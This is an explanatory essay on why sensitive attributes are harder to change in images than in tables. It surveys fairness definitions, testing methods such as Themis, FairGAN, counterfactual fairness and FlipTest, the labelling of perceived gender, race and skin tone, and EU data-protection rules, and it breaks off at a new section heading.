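# Why sensitive attributes are harder to change in images than in tables, and how fairness methods respond

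## Toggling a sensitive attribute in a table

Algorithmic fairness is the part of machine learning that studies whether automated decisions treat people differently because of characteristics such as sex, race or age. It usually studies classifiers, which are programs that learn from past examples to sort new cases into categories, such as hire or reject, high risk or low risk, and smiling or not smiling. A sensitive attribute is a characteristic that should not improperly influence such a decision.

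Part of the concern is legal. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) explain in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* that interpretations of Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act have produced two notions of discrimination. Disparate treatment means basing decisions on the protected characteristic itself, or deliberately on a proxy for it. Disparate impact means using rules that look neutral but harm one group without justification.

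Most early research on fair classifiers used tabular data, where each characteristic has its own column. An auditor can toggle an attribute such as sex by changing its value and leaving every other value the same, then run the classifier again to check directly whether its answer changes. A photograph has no such column, which explains much of the difficulty of testing image classifiers for fairness.

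### One person as a row and as a photograph

Suppose a woman of 34 applies for a job. The employer's table might hold her as one row:

| Sex (1 = female) | Age | Years of experience | Hair length (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 5 | 30 |

Lipton and colleagues included hair length in an artificial hiring dataset because it has no bearing on the job but correlates with sex. In the simplest case, a classifier multiplies each value in an applicant's row by a learned weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Anyone who can see the weights can see how much weight the sex column gets.

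A photograph of the same woman at 224 pixels a side, a common input size, has three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers in all. A neural network passes these through many layers of learned arithmetic to produce a score for, say, whether she is smiling. No single number gives her sex. Viewers infer it from her jaw, eyebrows, hair, make-up and clothes together, and the same pixels also carry information about her age, her pose and the lighting.

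*Image fairness in deep learning*, a 2022 survey by Tian and colleagues, contrasts how tables and images hold sensitive attributes. A table stores gender, age or race as a discrete value, often 0 or 1. Engineers can modify that value, so researchers developed methods that edit the records or generate new ones. An image has no explicit value for the attribute. It also contains countless other attributes, so nobody can check them all to confirm that a collection of images is balanced.

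Some image collections come with a table of annotations. CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs that fairness researchers often use, has 40 annotations per picture. But flipping an annotation does not change the pixels, which are all the classifier receives.

### Three definitions of fairness

A denotes the sensitive attribute, X everything else on record about a person, Y the true label (qualified or not), and Ŷ the classifier's prediction.

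Demographic parity requires the classifier to give the favourable prediction equally often in both groups:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

Equalized odds requires this only among people with the same true label. Hardt, Price and Srebro introduced it in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016):

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

The prediction may then differ between groups, but only as much as the true labels do. A hypothetical example with 100 men and 100 women shows how much the two requirements can differ.

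| | Qualified | Of these, hired | Unqualified | Of these, hired | Hired in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 60 | 48 (80%) | 40 | 4 (10%) | 52% |
| Women | 30 | 24 (80%) | 70 | 7 (10%) | 31% |

Equalized odds holds exactly here, but demographic parity fails by 21 percentage points. Suppose the employer closes that gap by also hiring the six remaining qualified women and 15 unqualified women. The employer now hires 52% of each group, but it hires 100% of qualified women and 80% of qualified men, and 31% of unqualified women and 10% of unqualified men. The equalized-odds gap (DEO), the largest difference in hiring rates between groups among people with the same true label, has risen from zero to about 21 points. When the share of qualified members differs between groups, no classifier that usefully distinguishes the qualified from the unqualified can satisfy both conditions.

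Both definitions belong to group fairness. They compare statistics of groups, so a model can satisfy them while treating individuals very differently. For example, a lender could approve a random 30% of its purple applicants and the 30% of its green applicants with the largest savings. The approval rates would be equal, even though the lender uses different rules for the two groups.

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed a condition on each person instead. Counterfactual fairness requires that a person's prediction be the same as it would have been had their sensitive attribute been different:

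P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

On both sides, the part after the bar describes the actual person, with attribute a and record x. The arrow means setting the attribute to a value and letting everything it causes change with it, while everything else stays the same. A model can be fair in one of the two senses and unfair in the other, in tables and, as researchers later found, in images.

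### Flipping the column

*Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) introduced Themis, a program that automates the toggle. The user supplies the software to be tested and a description of its valid inputs. Themis runs the software on a random input, then on the inputs that differ from it only in the sensitive attribute. If any of these produces a different output, the random input counts as a case of discrimination. The causal discrimination score is the share of random inputs that count as such cases. The test only compares outputs with each other, so it doesn't require knowing the right decision for any applicant.

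Themis keeps sampling until the margin of error is small enough. If the observed share is p after r inputs, the margin is z × √(p(1 − p)/r), where z depends on the desired confidence. When p is near 11%, a margin of five percentage points at 99% confidence (z = 2.58) requires about 260 random inputs.

Galhotra and colleagues tested 20 trained systems, 12 of them designed to avoid discrimination, on two standard tables, one of census incomes and one of German credit records. One system was a decision tree designed not to discriminate by gender. Its group score, the difference in favourable outcomes between men and women, was only 0.52%. But its causal score, the share of inputs for which flipping gender changed the output, was 11.27%. The group score can be much lower because changes that favour men offset changes that favour women. The same tree had a causal score of 38.40% for race, which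 it was not designed to ignore.

These percentages include sampling error of a point or two. In theory the group score can never exceed the causal score, yet for one system the estimated group score is 8.90% and the estimated causal score is 7.20%. Themis also draws its inputs from everything the description allows, so the 11.27% is a share of possible applicants, many of whom resemble no real person. Galhotra and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that a test restricted to realistic inputs can hide discrimination. They concede that characteristics such as age and education are correlated, so changing one alone may create an unrepresentative input.

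A more serious limit is that toggling a column has no effect if the model does not use it. Suppose the employer's model scores each applicant as years of experience minus 0.1 times hair length in centimetres, and the employer hires anyone who scores 3 or more. The employer rejects the woman in the table, who scores 5 − 3 = 2, but hires a man with the same experience and 10 cm of hair, who scores 4. Toggling the sex column changes no applicant's score, so Themis would report a causal discrimination score of zero for sex.

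Hair length serves here as a proxy, a feature correlated with the sensitive attribute, through which a model can depend on the attribute without taking it as an input. Lipton and colleagues show that if some function g recovers the attribute exactly from the other columns, so that A = g(X), then any rule f(X, A) that uses the attribute can be replaced by f(X, g(X)), which makes the same decisions without using the attribute's column. Proxies are rarely that accurate, but partial ones are common. Galhotra and colleagues cite Amazon's choice of areas for free same-day delivery in 2016 as an example. The software did not use race as an input, but its other inputs correlated with race, and it left out minority neighbourhoods when all the areas around them had the service.

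Toggling a sensitive attribute in a table changes one value and nothing else, so any change in the output must come from that value. If the output does not change, the auditor learns only that the model ignores the column. To learn more, the auditor needs either assumptions about what the attribute causes or a rule for matching people in one group to people in the other.

Toggling can also produce unrealistic records. The census table has a relationship column, and flipping the sex of someone listed there as "husband" yields a female husband. The credit study *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) gives the example of flipping race but keeping the zip code. Because of residential segregation, the resulting combination may rarely or never occur. A classifier's prediction for such a row is a guess, because the row is far from anything in its training data. Dahal and Kacker (2026) report in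 *TabChange* that fairness testers still simply flip the value, even those who otherwise try to generate natural-looking test cases.

### Changing the training records

Engineers can also use the toggle in training, by adding a copy of each record with the sex column flipped and the label unchanged. In the enlarged table, the sex column carries no information about the label, so using it doesn't improve the classifier's predictions. The proxies, however, keep all the information they had.

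In *FairGAN*, Xu and Zhang (2018) tested a method similar to this one on the Adult census table, which covers 48,842 people and labels whether each earns more than $50,000. They first measured how well the other columns predict a person's sex. A simple linear classifier had an average error of 15% across the two sexes, compared with 50% for random guessing, so deleting the sex column removes very little of the table's information about sex.

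FairGAN uses a generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces artificial records and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. The generator receives random noise and a value for sex, and produces the rest of the record, including the label. FairGAN adds a second discriminator, which learns to predict a generated record's sex value from the rest of the record. Training the generator against both discriminators moves it towards realistic records from which sex is hard to predict. A weight λ sets how much hiding sex counts relative to realism.

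For comparison, Xu and Zhang also generated records in the ordinary way and assigned the sex column at random. They then trained classifiers on each dataset, always without the sex column, and tested them on real people. These are the results for a linear classifier:

| Training data | Gap between men and women in predicted high incomes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Real records | 17.8 points | 84.7% |
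| Generated records, sex assigned at random | 15.8 points | 83.4% |
| FairGAN records | 4.6 points | 82.2% |

The dataset with random sex values looked almost perfectly fair in itself, with a gap of 0.25 percentage points between the sexes in the share of high-income labels. But the classifier trained on it was nearly as unequal as the one trained on the original data. FairGAN had to alter the other columns to reduce the classifier's gap, which lowered accuracy by two and a half points. FairGAN's 4.6-point gap is an average over five generated datasets with a standard deviation of 4.2, so a single run could be much better or much worse. A later system, *TabFairGAN* (2021), trains its generator for realism before adding the fairness constraint, a design intended to be more stable.

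Generators of this kind are useful for demographic parity. They cannot be used to determine what would have happened to the woman with five years of experience, because they generate new people and cannot produce a version of her.

### Carrying the change through a causal model

Counterfactual fairness does concern that woman. To apply it, Kusner and colleagues use a structural causal model, which is a set of equations that give each variable as a function of its causes and noise. The noise terms, written U, represent everything about a person that the recorded causes leave out. Computing a counterfactual with this model takes three steps.

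1. Abduction: infer the person's noise terms from what is on record about them.
2. Action: replace the equation for the sensitive attribute with the new value.
3. Prediction: run the equations forward with the person's own noise terms and see what the other variables become.

For the hiring example, assume two equations. Hair length is 10 cm, plus 20 cm if the person is a woman, plus a personal deviation U₁. Experience is a personal quantity U₂ that sex does not influence. Abduction on the woman's row gives U₁ = 30 − 10 − 20 = 0 and U₂ = 5. Action sets her sex to male. Prediction then gives a hair length of 10 + 0 + 0 = 10 cm and still five years of experience. Her score rises from 2 to 5 − 1 = 4, and the employer hires her. The model is therefore not counterfactually fair, even though toggling sex alone did not change the decision.

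The auditor's conclusion about one person depends on the equations' assumptions about how sex affects hair length and careers in general. With five years of experience, she reaches the threshold only if her counterfactual hair is 20 cm or shorter. If the first equation had put the average difference between the sexes at 5 cm instead of 20, her counterfactual hair would be 25 cm long, her score would be 2.5, and she would be rejected in both the actual and counterfactual cases. If the second equation had assumed that women lose two years of experience to career breaks, her counterfactual experience would be seven years and her score would be 6.

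The plain toggle can also flag a fair price as unfair. Kusner and colleagues describe an insurer that charges more for red cars. In their example, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. Let the preference for red be X = A + U, where A is 1 for that group and 0 otherwise, and U is aggressiveness. Let accident risk equal U. A price that rises with X alone passes the toggle test because it doesn't use the race column, yet it overcharges the group. The price X − A uses the race column and equals U. For a driver with A = 1 and U = 2, X is 3 and the price is 3 − 1 = 2. Had this driver belonged to the other group, X would have been 2 and the price would still have been 2 − 0 = 2. But the toggle changes A to 0 and leaves X at 3, so the price rises to 3 and fails the test even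 though it is fair.

*Counterfactual Fairness* demonstrates its method mainly on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. The task is to predict a student's first-year average from race, sex, undergraduate grades (GPA) and admission test score (LSAT). Kusner and colleagues believed that race and sex influence both GPA and LSAT, so no observed column was safe to use. They therefore assumed a hidden variable, knowledge, that is independent of race and sex and helps determine GPA, LSAT and first-year average. They inferred each student's knowledge from the record and used only that to predict the first-year average.

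The fair models were somewhat less accurate. The typical error was 0.873 for a model that used all the attributes, including race and sex, 0.894 for one that dropped race and sex, and 0.929 for the model based on knowledge. A variant that replaced knowledge with the part of each score that race and sex do not predict had an error of 0.918. When Kusner and colleagues regenerated the students' data with a different race, the predictions of the first two models shifted. Changing sex made almost no difference, because sex has very little effect on GPA or LSAT in the fitted equations.

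This test assumes that the causal model of law students is true. Its equations both define the fair predictor and generate the students on whom the other predictors fail. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that structural equations are generally unfalsifiable, even with experimental data, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same observations. They advise treating the model as provisional. Kasirzadeh and Smart argue in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) that applying counterfactual fairness first requires choosing which counterfactual worlds to consider and how to judge which are close to the actual world. The choice has practical effects. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) applies a rival criterion to the same law-school data and finds that it can lead to different conclusions about which models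 to use.

Recent work either accounts for uncertainty about the causal graph or automates the modelling. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) counts how many outcomes switch from unfavourable to favourable in the counterfactual and how many switch the other way, while allowing for doubt about which variable causes which. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) uses a language model to propagate the change. The model receives a table row and instructions to change the sensitive attribute, then only those features with a plausible causal path from it. The researchers check the results against causal links that an algorithm estimated from the same data. Because the true causal graph is unknown, agreement shows only that two automatic guesses coincide. Abduction, action and prediction have also become the template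 for causal models of images.

### Matching people across groups

An auditor without a causal model can instead look for a real or realistic counterpart, such as a man who resembles a given woman in what matters. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* matches credit applicants on financial features and expressly makes no claim that the match is what the applicant would have been with a different sensitive attribute. Dahal and Kacker's TabChange learns the counterpart from the data. It first measures how much information the sensitive column shares with each of the other columns. If the largest value is 0.1 or less, as it is for race and sex in COMPAS, a widely used set of criminal-justice records, TabChange only flips the sensitive value. For sex in the census table, the largest value is 0.27, because of the relationship column. In that case, TabChange compresses the row into a code from which a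 second network cannot recover the sex, then rebuilds the row from that code with the other sex.

Results vary a lot from table to table. Dahal and Kacker counted how often each method produced a row that broke no regularity of the dataset and stayed closer to the original than its rivals did. When sex was changed in the census table, TabChange did this for 63.9% of people and an older generator for 32.8%. On a table of public health coverage, the rates were 1.5% for TabChange and 97.4% for the older generator. The threshold is also applied to one column at a time. Several columns that each reveal little about sex can reveal a lot together, and a direct flip would leave that combined proxy in place.

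*FlipTest* (Black, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2019) matches whole groups at once by optimal transport, a mathematical technique for turning one distribution into another at the lowest total cost. The cost of pairing a woman with a man is the square of the summed absolute differences between their features. For example, suppose the woman with 5 years of experience and 30 cm of hair applies together with a woman with 8 years and 25 cm. One man has 6 years and 10 cm, and the other has 9 years and 5 cm. Pairing them in that order costs 21² + 21² = 882, while the other pairing costs 29² + 17² = 1,130, so optimal transport chooses the first.

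The hair-length model gives the first woman a score of 2 and her counterpart a 5, so the employer rejects her and hires him. The second woman and her counterpart both get the job. Black and colleagues call the people whose outcome differs from their counterpart's the flipset, and they split it by whether people do worse or better than their counterparts. The first woman belongs to the disadvantaged part. However, her counterpart has a year more experience than she does, whereas the causal model above held her experience fixed. Matching carries over every difference between the groups, whether or not sex causes it. Black and colleagues accept this, and they list the features that change most within the flipset so that a person who knows the field can judge whether the model may use them.

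An exact matching of thousands of people is slow to compute, unstable from sample to sample, and undefined for anyone outside the sample, so FlipTest trains a generative adversarial network to approximate it. Black and colleagues tested this approximation by mapping a distribution onto an identical copy of itself, which should produce no flips. It produced about 3% in each direction, so flipsets smaller than that mean little.

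In one trial, Black and colleagues built a policing model that scored people only on age and narcotics arrests, the latter correlated with race. Toggling race would have revealed no bias, because race was not an input. FlipTest found that 1,290 of the 3,683 black subjects the model marked as high risk had white counterparts marked as low risk. The reverse was true in only four cases. Narcotics arrests, the source of bias the researchers had planted, was the feature that differed most within the flipset.

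Another trial used the hair-length data of Lipton and colleagues, in which women average 5 years of experience and men 11. The model was trained with a method meant to equalize hiring rates, and it came close, hiring 27% of the men and 30% of the women. It did this by rewarding long hair. Out of 10,000 women, FlipTest found 715 whom the model rejected while hiring their male counterparts, and 1,215 whom it hired while rejecting their counterparts. The disadvantaged women had shorter hair and more experience than average. With an exact matching, the difference between the two counts would equal the difference in hires, which is at most about 400 given the rounded rates. The counts differ by 500, so the approximate matching added some error, but the flipsets are still far above the 3% level.

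Black and colleagues also compared FlipTest with the causal method on the law-school data. They trained one model to predict first-year averages and another to predict whether a student would land in the top half of the class. They then produced counterparts for black applicants using Kusner and colleagues' causal equations and, separately, optimal transport. Predicted averages shifted in much the same way under both methods. In the top-half model, changing race improved the prediction for 811 applicants with the causal counterparts and 835 with the transport counterparts, and no one's prediction got worse under either method. Both methods ranked LSAT above GPA among the features that changed. The applicants whose predictions improved under optimal transport tended to have higher grades and test scores than those whose predictions improved under the causal method.

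Black and colleagues conclude that FlipTest can give nearly the same results as a causal model without needing one. It did on this dataset, but the dataset was a favourable case. The classifier used race as a direct input with some weight, so even a plain toggle would have changed the scores it produced. More important, the causal model assumes that race has no causes of its own and shares no causes with the applicants' two scores. Under that assumption, the counterfactual versions of the black applicants have, as a group, the same distribution of those scores as the white applicants, which is the distribution optimal transport is designed to match. The two methods can then differ only in how they pair individuals, and there is limited room for that with just two scores per person.

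Causal and transport-based counterfactuals differ when the sensitive attribute and the outcome share a common cause. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) draws a causal diagram for a score that predicts reoffending, in which birthplace influences both race and the score. A causal counterfactual would keep a defendant's birthplace and change only what follows from race, such as the prior criminal record. If birthplace is among the features, transport would change it too, along with everything else that differs between the groups.

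Matching does not need the causal equations, but like the other methods for tables, it does need a column that assigns each person to a group. For a set of photographs, someone first has to decide what that column would record.

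## Deciding what the attribute is in an image

The job applicant probably entered the 1 under "sex" herself on a form. An auditor who has only her photograph must decide what "sex" refers to before comparing men with women or editing a picture of one into a picture of the other. Race and age raise the same problem.

One option is to use self-reported identity. An auditor can then check whether a classifier makes more mistakes on people who call themselves women. Most large face datasets were built from web pictures and lack self-reports, although a few newer ones include them.

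Another option is the perceived attribute, which an annotator judges from the picture. Conclusions about women then apply to people the annotators saw as women. That may be the group of interest, since an employer who discriminates from a photograph also acts on what they see. But the group will include some people who don't identify as women and leave out some who do.

The narrowest way to define the attribute is as an observable feature, such as a beard, long hair or a shade of skin. An auditor can establish, for example, that adding a beard lowers a classifier's smile score. To extend that result from beards to men, the auditor would also need to know how many men have beards and what else in men's faces affects the score.

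A person's actual age, the age strangers would guess, and the signs of age in a photograph can differ. For example, an applicant may be 34 but have some grey hair in her photograph, and strangers might guess she is 40. A classifier that underrates people who look 40 will underrate her, but an audit that groups people by date of birth will count her among the 34-year-olds.

### How disagreeing labels change a measured gap

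Suppose a smile classifier errs on 20% of 1,000 women and 10% of 1,000 men, going by self-report, so the gap is 10 percentage points. The auditor has only annotators' labels, and these sometimes disagree with the self-reports. The measured gap then depends on whom the annotators place in the other group:

| People the annotators mislabel | Error among labelled women | Error among labelled men | Measured gap |
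|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20.0% | 10.0% | 10.0 points |
| 100 women and 100 men, at random | 19.0% | 11.0% | 8.0 points |
| 100 women, on 60 of whom the classifier errs | 15.6% | 14.5% | 1.0 point |
| 100 women, on none of whom the classifier errs | 22.2% | 9.1% | 13.1 points |

Random mislabelling always shrinks the gap. If a share m₁ of the people labelled as women are men, and a share m₂ of the people labelled as men are women, then

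measured gap = (1 − m₁ − m₂) × true gap

In the second row this gives (1 − 0.1 − 0.1) × 10 = 8. The formula assumes that the classifier does as well on mislabelled people as on the rest of their own group, which is often doubtful. For example, a woman with very short hair may confuse both the annotators and the classifier. The third row shows that such cases can hide nearly the whole gap.

More photographs won't fix this error, because it comes from the labels, not from sampling. The auditor can calculate the gap separately with each annotator's labels and report the range, but that won't reveal a mistake all the annotators share. Dropping the faces the annotators disagree about makes the labels more consistent, but it removes people whose looks fit neither group well, and the classifier may fail most often on those people.

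### Two working definitions

Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, define gender as the gender people perceive in an image. They test gender classifiers on artificial faces, which have no gender identity because they don't depict real people. People can still perceive a gender in such a face, just as they see Michelangelo's *David* as male although it is marble.

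Balakrishnan and colleagues distinguish intrinsic attributes, which belong to the person, from extrinsic ones, which onlookers report. An emotion, for example, involves a bodily state and a feeling, but an onlooker sees only the facial expression. A face classifier has no access to intrinsic attributes either, and its developers train it to predict what onlookers report. When it outputs a "gender", it predicts how a casual observer would describe the person's appearance.

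Balakrishnan and colleagues had observers rate gender in five steps, which left room for doubtful cases, and age and skin tone in six classes each. They acknowledge that researchers often model gender identity with several dimensions, but their observers could reliably report only one, from male to female. Because different observers gave consistent ratings, the team treats the average ratings as objective quantities.

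Consistency is good evidence that the ratings measure something stable, but not that they measure gender identity, because observers who share a stereotype will also agree with each other. If they all read long hair as female, their ratings will be consistent but will partly measure hair length. Observers from another culture might agree with each other on different answers.

Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, chose visible features instead. They edited faces to test a smile classifier trained on CelebA's celebrity photographs. CelebA's annotations are all yes-or-no, but Denton and colleagues point out that almost none of the attributes really are, except whether the person wears earrings, a hat, a necklace or a necktie. Hair colour and nose size are matters of degree, and "Attractive" and "Chubby" are value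 judgements. Whether a face is labelled yes or no for these depends on the annotators and their instructions.

Denton and colleagues edited several of these attributes but declined to edit "Male", partly because the annotation treats gender as binary and visible. They argue that reporting results in those terms condones a classification that harms people who don't fit it. They also point out that celebrities display a narrow range of gender expression, so an edit based on the annotation would change a set of correlated features that one culture reads as signs of gender. They write that publishing such edits, even with careful explanation, could suggest that men and women do and should look a certain way. They advise researchers to edit only observable facial characteristics.

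The point about celebrities concerns measurement as well as ethics. If an edit changes make-up, hair and jaw together, an auditor cannot tell which change affected the classifier's score. The other two reasons depend on weighing possible harm against what the audit could reveal. The refusal does limit the audit, because an auditor who edits only beards and make-up cannot report directly whether the system treats women worse.

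Denton and colleagues could not entirely avoid using the "Male" annotation either. When they constructed the other edits, they balanced their example pictures on it to keep features correlated with gender out of those edits. They also edited "Young", which is a judgement about a person's age more than an observable feature like a beard.

### Can race or sex be changed on its own?

The refusal also reflects a philosophical objection, cited by Denton and colleagues, that race and gender may not be attributes one can change while holding everything else fixed.

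Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann develop this idea for sex in *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020), which examines the kind of causal diagrams that counterfactual fairness relies on. One diagram has an arrow from sex to a student's choice of department and another from sex to career objectives. Drawing it this way assumes modularity, meaning that each arrow stands for a separate mechanism that someone could in theory switch off without disturbing the others.

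Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare sex with religious status. Belonging to a religion consists of having certain beliefs and practices, rather than causing them in the way that smoking causes cancer. Without them, there is no religious status to change. They argue that race and sex are also social categories of this kind, made up in part of the roles and expectations that the diagram shows as effects. They therefore reject the diagram's implication that sex could lose any of these connections and still mean what it means in our world. Kohler-Hausmann had made a similar case about race in a law journal in 2019.

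After reviewing work in philosophy and the social sciences, Kasirzadeh and Smart conclude in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* that the counterfactual approach can require an incoherent theory of what social categories are. They suggest that in most cases these categories may not admit counterfactual manipulation. If so, we would lack the basis for judging whether a claim about what would have happened to someone if their race had been different is true or false.

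Suppose an auditor wants to edit a photograph of a man to show how he would look if he were black. The auditor has to decide whether to keep the man's haircut, his clothes and the street behind him. If being a black man in his society consists partly in such things, no fact about the world determines which of them should stay.

The usual reply is to study perceived race instead of race. The legal scholar James Greiner and the statistician Donald Rubin argued in 2011 that an experimenter can change what a decision-maker perceives, even if nobody can change the underlying trait. Hiring audits do this by sending employers matched applications under names that suggest different races. The applicants' earlier experiences, such as schooling, count as fixed background. The political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow added in 2016 that race is a bundle of elements, including skin colour, dialect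 and neighbourhood, some of which an experimenter can vary separately.

This reply fits image classifiers well because a classifier, like an employer reading applications, receives only signs of an attribute such as race. An auditor can change those signs and run the classifier again. Testing whether darkening the skin in a picture changes the score doesn't require a theory of race.

The objection does, however, narrow the conclusion. A name can suggest social class as well as race, and a beard can suggest age. To describe the effect of a name as racial discrimination, the experimenter has to know what the name means to people in that society, which is the kind of knowledge Hu and Kohler-Hausmann consider essential. The experiment is still valid, but it directly measures the effect of a cue, and describing that as an effect of race requires a further argument.

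*A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* avoids modularity in another way. It defines a social category as a grouping of people, whether or not its members share any attribute. It then uses backtracking counterfactuals, which leave the causal equations unchanged and work out what different starting conditions would have led to a different present. The auditor doesn't have to imagine an intervention on race, but still needs a causal model and has to defend its equations.

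The objection applies to a table only when the auditor carries the change in sex into other columns. The plain toggle just changes a symbol in a cell. The program has no other direct access to the person's sex, so the toggle resembles swapping the name on an application, and it is a coherent test whatever sex turns out to be. The hiring example went further. It needed one equation for the effect of sex on hair length and another for its effect on experience, and treating the two as separate is the modularity assumption.

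A table's column also depends on somebody's definition. Denton and colleagues mention a face recognition study that took its categories of race, age and gender from Florida police records. But once the column exists, changing it is trivial. Even the smallest edit to a photograph requires deciding which visible features belong to the attribute. An auditor working with a table can put that question off until the change has to spread to other columns.

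### Skin tone as a narrower label

Many auditors label skin tone because it is easier to define than race. The most common scale comes from the dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick, who devised it in the 1970s to classify how skin reacts to sunlight. It has six types, from skin that always burns to skin that never does. Computer vision researchers usually treat the types as six shades instead and judge them from photographs. The sociologist Ellis Monk developed a ten-shade scale, which Google released in 2022, to represent darker skin in more detail.

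Both scales run from light to dark. In 2023 William Thong, Przemyslaw Joniak and Alice Xiang proposed adding hue, which runs from red to yellow. They use a standard colour system in which L\* is lightness, a\* runs from green to red and b\* from blue to yellow. The hue angle is

h = arctan(b\* / a\*)

Two patches of skin can have the same lightness but different hues. A patch with a\* = 15 and b\* = 15 has a hue angle of 45°, while an equally light patch with a\* = 10 and b\* = 20 has a hue angle of about 63° and looks yellower. A scale based only on lightness would put both in the same class.

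None of these measures covers face shape, hair texture or dress, which can all lead people and classifiers to assign someone a race. A Korean and a Norwegian applicant may have the same skin tone, and an audit that groups people by skin tone would miss any difference in how a system treats them. The measured colour also depends on lighting and camera settings, so one person can fall into different classes in two photographs.

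A narrower label also doesn't remove entanglement, which means that one attribute in an image cannot be changed without changing others. Balakrishnan and colleagues examined a well-known test set of parliamentary portraits from Scandinavia and Africa, on which commercial gender classifiers had made the most errors with darker-skinned women. Almost none of the light-skinned women in the set have short hair, so differences in error rates between skin tones could be partly due to hairstyle. Their own experiment with edited faces suggested that hair length and other features contributed to the errors, but not skin tone.

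### Who may record these labels in the European Union

The choice of attribute also determines which legal rules apply. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in *Article 9 Processing of special categories of personal data*, prohibits processing data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, with exceptions such as the person's explicit consent. Sexual orientation, religion and health have the same protection. Sex and age are not on the list of special categories in the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Special Category Data*, so an auditor can record them under the GDPR's ordinary rules. *Some HCI Priorities for GDPR-Compliant Machine Learning* (2018) contrasts this with the UK's Equality Act, which covers both.

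A photograph of a face is not automatically sensitive data, according to recital 51 of the GDPR, reproduced in ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals*. A guess about the person's race probably is, because the EU's Court of Justice has ruled that processing that can reveal such information counts as processing sensitive data. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* cites this ruling. An auditor who labels photographs of real people with perceived race therefore needs an exception to the GDPR's ban on processing sensitive data.

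The EU's AI Act contains one for detecting and correcting bias. It originally covered only providers, meaning developers, of high-risk systems. On 27 July 2026, an amendment replaced it with Article 4a. That article, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also covers providers of other AI systems and models, as well as deployers, the organisations that use AI systems. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) justify the extension on the grounds that bias can also arise in systems that are not high-risk, such as some tools that score applications for public permits.

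The processing must be strictly necessary, and six conditions apply:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- Technical measures limit re-use of the data and protect them, for instance by pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, under confidentiality obligations and with documented controls.
- No other party receives the data or has access to them.
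- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not do.

Article 4a does not allow an auditor to use race labels on real people if artificial faces, like those of Balakrishnan and colleagues, could give the answer. Its limits on access and storage make it hard to share a race-labelled collection or keep it for the next audit. The article also mentions only providers and deployers, so an independent auditor would have to work on behalf of one or rely on another exception, such as explicit consent.

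Article 4a permits such processing but does not require anyone outside the high-risk rules to look for bias. *It's complicated* (2025), which discusses the earlier version of the provision, describes it as a right for providers in a law better known for its burdens. Providers of high-risk systems will have to examine their data for bias, but according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the high-risk obligations start on 2 December 2027 for many systems and in August 2028 for others.

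Labelling by machine also raises a legal issue, because the AI Act bans systems that categorise individuals from biometric data, such as facial images, to infer their race, sexual orientation or certain other traits. Sex and age are not on that list. The ban exempts the labelling of lawfully acquired datasets. One reason for the exemption, according to the *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (February 2025), is to allow checks that a dataset represents all groups equally. A developer may therefore use an attribute classifier, a model that predicts the sensitive attribute from an image, to sort training photographs by race for that purpose, provided the data protection conditions are also met. Selling the same model to infer the race of individual customers would fall under the ban. Under the guidelines, a system that only sorts people by skin colour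 is not banned.

These rules may change again. On 21 October, EU member states announced a negotiating position on amending the GDPR (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). It includes an exception for sensitive data in the development and operation of AI systems, with added safeguards, according to the Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Negotiations will begin only after the European Parliament has agreed its own position.

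## Finding where the attribute shows in an image

Once a set of photographs has labels for perceived gender, an auditor can find out which parts of the pictures carry information about it. Xu and Zhang did the equivalent for the census table when they predicted people's sex from the other columns. With photographs, the auditor hides part of each picture and tests what is left:

1. Alter every photograph in the same way, for example by painting a black rectangle over the person.
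2. Train an attribute classifier on some of the altered photographs.
3. Test it on altered photographs that it has not seen.
4. Compare the result with chance. If the classifier does better, whatever is still visible carries information about the attribute.

Each alteration needs its own classifier. One trained on whole photographs might fail on covered ones merely because its training images contained no black rectangles.

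The usual measure of success is the AUC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Suppose the classifier gives each picture a score, with a higher score meaning the picture is more likely to show a woman. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen picture of a woman scores higher than a randomly chosen picture of a man, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. If three women score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two men score 0.6 and 0.2, the woman scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 83%. Unlike the share of correct answers, the AUC doesn't rise when a program always picks the larger group. If 69% of the pictures show men, a program that always answers "man" is right 69% of the time, but its AUC is 50%.

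### Gender cues in everyday photographs

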